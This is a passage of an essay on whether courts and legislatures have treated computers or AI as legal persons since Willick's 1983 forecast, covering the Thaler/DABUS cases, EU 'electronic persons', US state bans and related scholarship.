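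One of the labels, for entities that sufficiently resemble a natural person, is the closest to Willick's criterion. Most of the others have little to do with resemblance. Judges asked whether the entity could own property, make contracts, take on debts or exist indefinitely, and whether it consisted of individual human beings. Some treated the identity of an entity's creator as irrelevant, which would help counter the objection that computers are made by people. A lack of autonomy could count against an entity.

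Legal scholars writing about AI had concentrated on autonomy, intelligence and awareness. Banteka found the courts' approach too inconsistent to support personhood for AI, and thought the courts' record should make legislators hesitate too. She also criticized courts for reasoning circularly when they grant an entity rights because it is a person but don't explain what made it one. Several of the conditions are open to the same criticism. One is the power to own property, which usually results from legal personhood, so a computer that the law treats as property could not meet this condition until the law had already recognized it as a person.

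This is limited evidence against Willick's expectation that likeness would persuade judges. Banteka looked for cases about companies and excluded those about fetuses and abortion, because judges in cases about biological beings used different factors. Her sample therefore leaves out most of the human precedents Willick relied on. None of the fifty-three cases could show how a judge would treat a machine that talked and reasoned like a person, and judges ruling only on companies such as railroads and banks had little reason to ask about minds.

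Banteka recommends that judges resist analogy and work from the conditions that courts have applied. That would make judges state their reasons more clearly, but they would still need analogy because the conditions come from disputes over companies and public bodies. A judge would have to decide whether a computer is enough like those organizations for the same conditions to apply.

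## What courts, legislatures and scholars did after 1983

Willick had predicted that courts would recognize computers as persons, perhaps soon, and that a movement for their "emancipation" could succeed quickly.

In the forty-three years since Willick made his argument, no American court has recognized a computer as a legal person. Computers improved enormously over that time, and by the 2020s ordinary people were holding long conversations with them. But judges have addressed machine personhood only indirectly, in disputes over patents and copyrights. Several states have directly ruled it out by law.

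The emancipation movement has stayed very small. Harris mentions an American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, founded in 1999, which aims to protect the rights of "all artificially created sentient beings". The society has not won a legal right for any machine.

### Machines as inventors and authors

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought the best-known cases. In July 2019 he filed two US patent applications, for a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container", and named a program called DABUS as the sole inventor of both. He submitted the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf, along with a document assigning himself all of the program's rights as an inventor (Stark 2022, *Thaler v. Vidal*).

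That document shows that the case had little to do with freeing a machine. DABUS was not a party, and Thaler would have owned the patents if he had won. The assignment was also legally odd, because a program that is itself property has no rights to transfer.

The patent office refused the applications and a district court agreed. On August 5, 2022, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the refusal. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the Supreme Court had held in 2012 that this word in a statute means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise. The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". Judge Leonard Stark wrote that the court therefore had no need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", meaning the nature of invention and the rights, if any, of AI systems. Inventors must normally swear that they believe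 the invention is theirs, and Stark expressly left open whether an AI system can believe anything. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023.

The ruling leaves general personhood undecided because legal persons and inventors are different categories. Stark noted that the Federal Circuit had already held that corporations, which are legal persons, cannot be inventors. So even if a legislature made DABUS a legal person, DABUS still could not be named as the inventor on a patent.

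Thaler also lost his copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., on March 18, 2025. He had tried to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with a system he called the Creativity Machine as its author. Judge Patricia Millett (2025) based her reasoning on details of the Copyright Act of 1976. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer needs a signature. These rules make little sense for a machine, so Millett concluded that "author" means a human being. A company can be "considered the author" of work it pays for, but a human must have created the work first.

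One of Millett's reasons was that authors must be able to own property, and machines cannot. This reasoning is nearly circular, like the property condition in the older cases Banteka examined, but Millett avoided circularity by adding that no single feature was essential. For example, married women in the nineteenth century were authors under copyright law even though they could not own the copyrights. This example would have suited Willick because it shows the law recognizing an excluded group for one purpose while denying it rights for another.

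Millett came closest to Willick's question when she wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". She offered no evidence for this, and it was one of seven observations about the statute's wording. She also considered more capable machines, such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and wrote that Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with them when they arrived. Willick had hoped that machines' growing likeness to people would push judges to act, but Millett treated it as a reason to wait for legislators.

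On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says this ends Thaler's case "at least for now". Declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision. Millett had declined to decide whether the Constitution itself requires human authors, so whether Congress could extend copyright to machines remains unsettled.

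Thaler also lost in Britain, where the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously on December 20, 2023, that only a natural person can be named as an inventor, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The End of the Road for DABUS and Dr Thaler*. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) reports that Lord Kitchin made clear that the appeal did not concern whether the law should widen the word "inventor" to include machines.

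South Africa, which does not examine whether an invention deserves a patent before granting one, issued Stephen Thaler a patent naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In July 2021 an Australian judge, Jonathan Beach, held that an inventor could be a thing as well as a person, but he did not treat DABUS as a legal person. Five judges reversed his decision in April 2022.

These cases are some evidence against Willick's view that courts would respond to what machines can do. Thaler lost in both the US and the UK, even though the US patent office did not challenge his account of DABUS inventing things on its own and the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trademarks (Respondent)* (2023) records that the point was not in issue there either. But the judges were interpreting statutes that Congress and Parliament wrote with humans in mind, and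 nobody has yet brought a serious claim that a machine is a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment.

### Electronic persons in Europe

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a new legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Parliament suggested this only because it worried that an injured person might be unable to show which human was at fault. It did not claim that robots had interests of their own.

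The European Parliament's proposal of legal personhood for AI had no legal force. Critics, including Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned that it could help people escape liability. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against it, and the European Commission did not take it up. In October 2020 Parliament reversed its position in a resolution stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. Four years later the EU extended its rules on defective products to cover software, so that a person harmed by a faulty program can claim against its maker.

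Europe thus dealt with at least part of the problem without creating a new kind of legal person. This seriously weakens any argument for machine personhood that rests on its practical benefits, because a legislature can usually get the same benefits by deciding which human or company pays.

### State laws against AI personhood

American legislatures began by prohibiting legal personhood for AI. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, a state representative in Idaho, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho then passed a law that Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes as the first of its kind. It provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. The statute, *Personhood Status* in the Idaho Code, also preserves the status of companies and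 other bodies that the state recognized before July 2022. Utah's 2024 law is more explicit about who must obey, forbidding any "governmental entity" to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI.

Lists of these laws often wrongly include North Dakota. Its 2023 bill began as a ban that would have covered even corporations, but Liebman found that legislators removed the prohibition before passing it. The enacted law gives a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

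According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), Tennessee also passed a bill in 2026 that excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person", by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among the measures that Governor Bill Lee signed. Excluding AI from "natural person" would not by itself rule out legal personhood, since corporations are legal persons without being natural persons. But AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* treats the law as a ban on every kind of legal personhood for AI.

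Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that it had cleared a Senate committee. At the end of June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) mentioned only the House vote. That may mean the bill stalled, though the same article still listed Tennessee's bill as pending.

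Ohio's bill is the most detailed. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, an AI system could not marry, own property, run a company or bear liability. Its owner or user would be responsible for the harm it caused, even if the system was described as "aligned" or "ethically trained". The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from blaming their software, according to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists three committee hearings that autumn but no vote. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends this month.

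Ohio's bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law, and Missouri's *HB 1769* would do the same. Claggett's aim does not require this declaration, because an owner can be liable whether or not the machine feels anything. The declaration also could not change whether a machine is sentient. It could only require judges to ignore any evidence of sentience, which an inherent claim to personhood would need.

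A later legislature can repeal these state laws, and a federal court ruling that an intelligent machine was a constitutional person would override them. The Regulatory Review therefore goes too far when it objects that they close the question permanently. The laws block the more modest versions of Willick's forecast, such as a state judge allowing a program to hold a bank account, but they leave open the most ambitious one, constitutional personhood.

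*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article on AI and embryos, compares these bans with laws on the unborn and notes that Idaho and Utah also declare embryos to be people. The argument is that if an embryo counts because of what it could become, then so might an AI system that may come to share human characteristics. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an embryo develops into a particular child, whereas a company usually replaces an AI system with a different one. Still, it shows that legislators were not applying a single test of personhood. Liebman goes further and argues that they used the word "person" to express their views about who should matter.

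Liebman also thinks judges are too willing to leave such questions to legislatures. He points out that courts regularly do this when advocates seek personhood for animals, and he urges judges to decide for themselves, as Willick assumed they would.

### Bayern's company without members

Another route avoids asking anyone to recognize a machine. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing company law might already let software control a legal person. Yampolskiy presented the idea to a general audience as a path to recognition that needed no new legislation. It works roughly like this:

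1. Someone sets up a limited liability company, or LLC, and becomes its only member, which is the LLC's equivalent of a shareholder.
2. The company adopts an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers money and other property to the company, perhaps including the program itself.
4. The founder resigns, leaving a company with no members and a program in charge.

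The company could then sign leases, hire people and sue. The program would still not be a legal person, and it might even be the property of the company it ran. But the outcome resembles Steven Roberts's December 1983 forecast that a computer could come to hold a corporation's rights indirectly.

The last step is the weakest, because under many state laws an LLC dissolves after a certain period without members, often ninety days. Defenders of the scheme reply that two such companies could each be the other's only member. A judge might well decide that no legislature intended this, and no American court appears to have ruled on it.

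The bans in Idaho and Utah may not reach such a company, because the legal person is the LLC, and states routinely recognize LLCs. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey arguing that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the status of AI-operated companies. Ohio's bill would address this gap by voiding any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager.

Bayern's scheme is purely instrumental, and it would not stop a creditor from taking the company's computers and wiping them.

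### Protection without legal status

A machine might also get some protection while remaining property. On October 8, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective November 12. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic does not claim that its models can suffer, and The Regulatory Review quotes it as calling their moral status "deeply uncertain".

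The ban gives the models no legal rights. It is a condition that Anthropic sets for its customers and can drop, and a model cannot enforce it against a user or Anthropic. But the rule exists in case cruelty is bad for the model itself.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, rejects that reason, arguing that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This objection would hold even if AI systems did suffer. It applies more to how a company trains its models than to a rule about customers' behavior, which a company can enforce without telling the model anything.

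Willick imagined a dispute over whether the law should treat computers as equals. The two companies' dispute is much narrower, and a court could accept either side's position without recognizing a model as a legal person.

### The article's reception

The philosopher and AI researcher Margaret Boden was one of the few to cite Willick's article early on, in a 1984 article on AI and social forecasting. She remarked that whether computer systems have intentions, "the capacity to engage in frolic, or even rights" might be more than an academic question. In law, "frolic" is when an employee leaves their work to do private business, for which the employer is usually not liable. Harris also found a 1987 article advising software engineers about possible new computer crime laws.

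Solum's 1992 essay did not cite Willick and became far better known. When Harris checked Google Scholar in 2021, the essay had 628 citations, more than half of them from 2018 onward. Harris also searched the text of 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities and found Solum's name in 27 and Willick's in 4. Harris did not check each match by hand, but a few errors would not explain such a large gap.

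Harris considers reasons besides the place of publication for the attention Solum received. Solum covered practical questions of liability and connected the subject to general theories of personhood. Writing nine years after Willick may also have helped him, though Curtis Karnow, a lawyer who proposed "electronic personalities" in 1994, attracted much less attention.

An article's subject seems to have mattered as well as where it was published. Karnow published his 1994 article in a law journal, yet his 1996 article on liability had nearly three times as many citations. Lawyers had clients who needed to know who would pay for a computer's mistakes, but they had no computer clients seeking legal personhood.

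Robert Freitas had a similar experience to Willick's. He published once on the subject, in a magazine for law students, and other writers largely ignored the article, *The Legal Rights of Robots*, for about twenty years. In it he listed groups that the law had at some time treated as nonpersons, including Black people, women, foreigners, prisoners and Jews. He thought a self-aware robot that spoke English and could make moral choices should count as a "robot person", with a citizen's duties as well as rights. This is a lower standard than Willick's perfect duplication, since a robot could make moral choices without resembling people in other ways. Freitas predicted only that questions of "machine rights" would arise, and they have.

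In 1988, Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners for Hawaii's court system, wrote of a "strong possibility" that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, despite what they called "constant cynicism" from colleagues. They relied less on precedent than Willick did. They expected advances in AI to change how people saw robots, and drew on Indigenous and Eastern traditions that extend moral concern to animals and even rocks. Their period runs from 2013 to 2038, so the forecast has not yet failed. It is also easier to satisfy than Willick's, because a single legislature granting robots a few limited rights might be enough.
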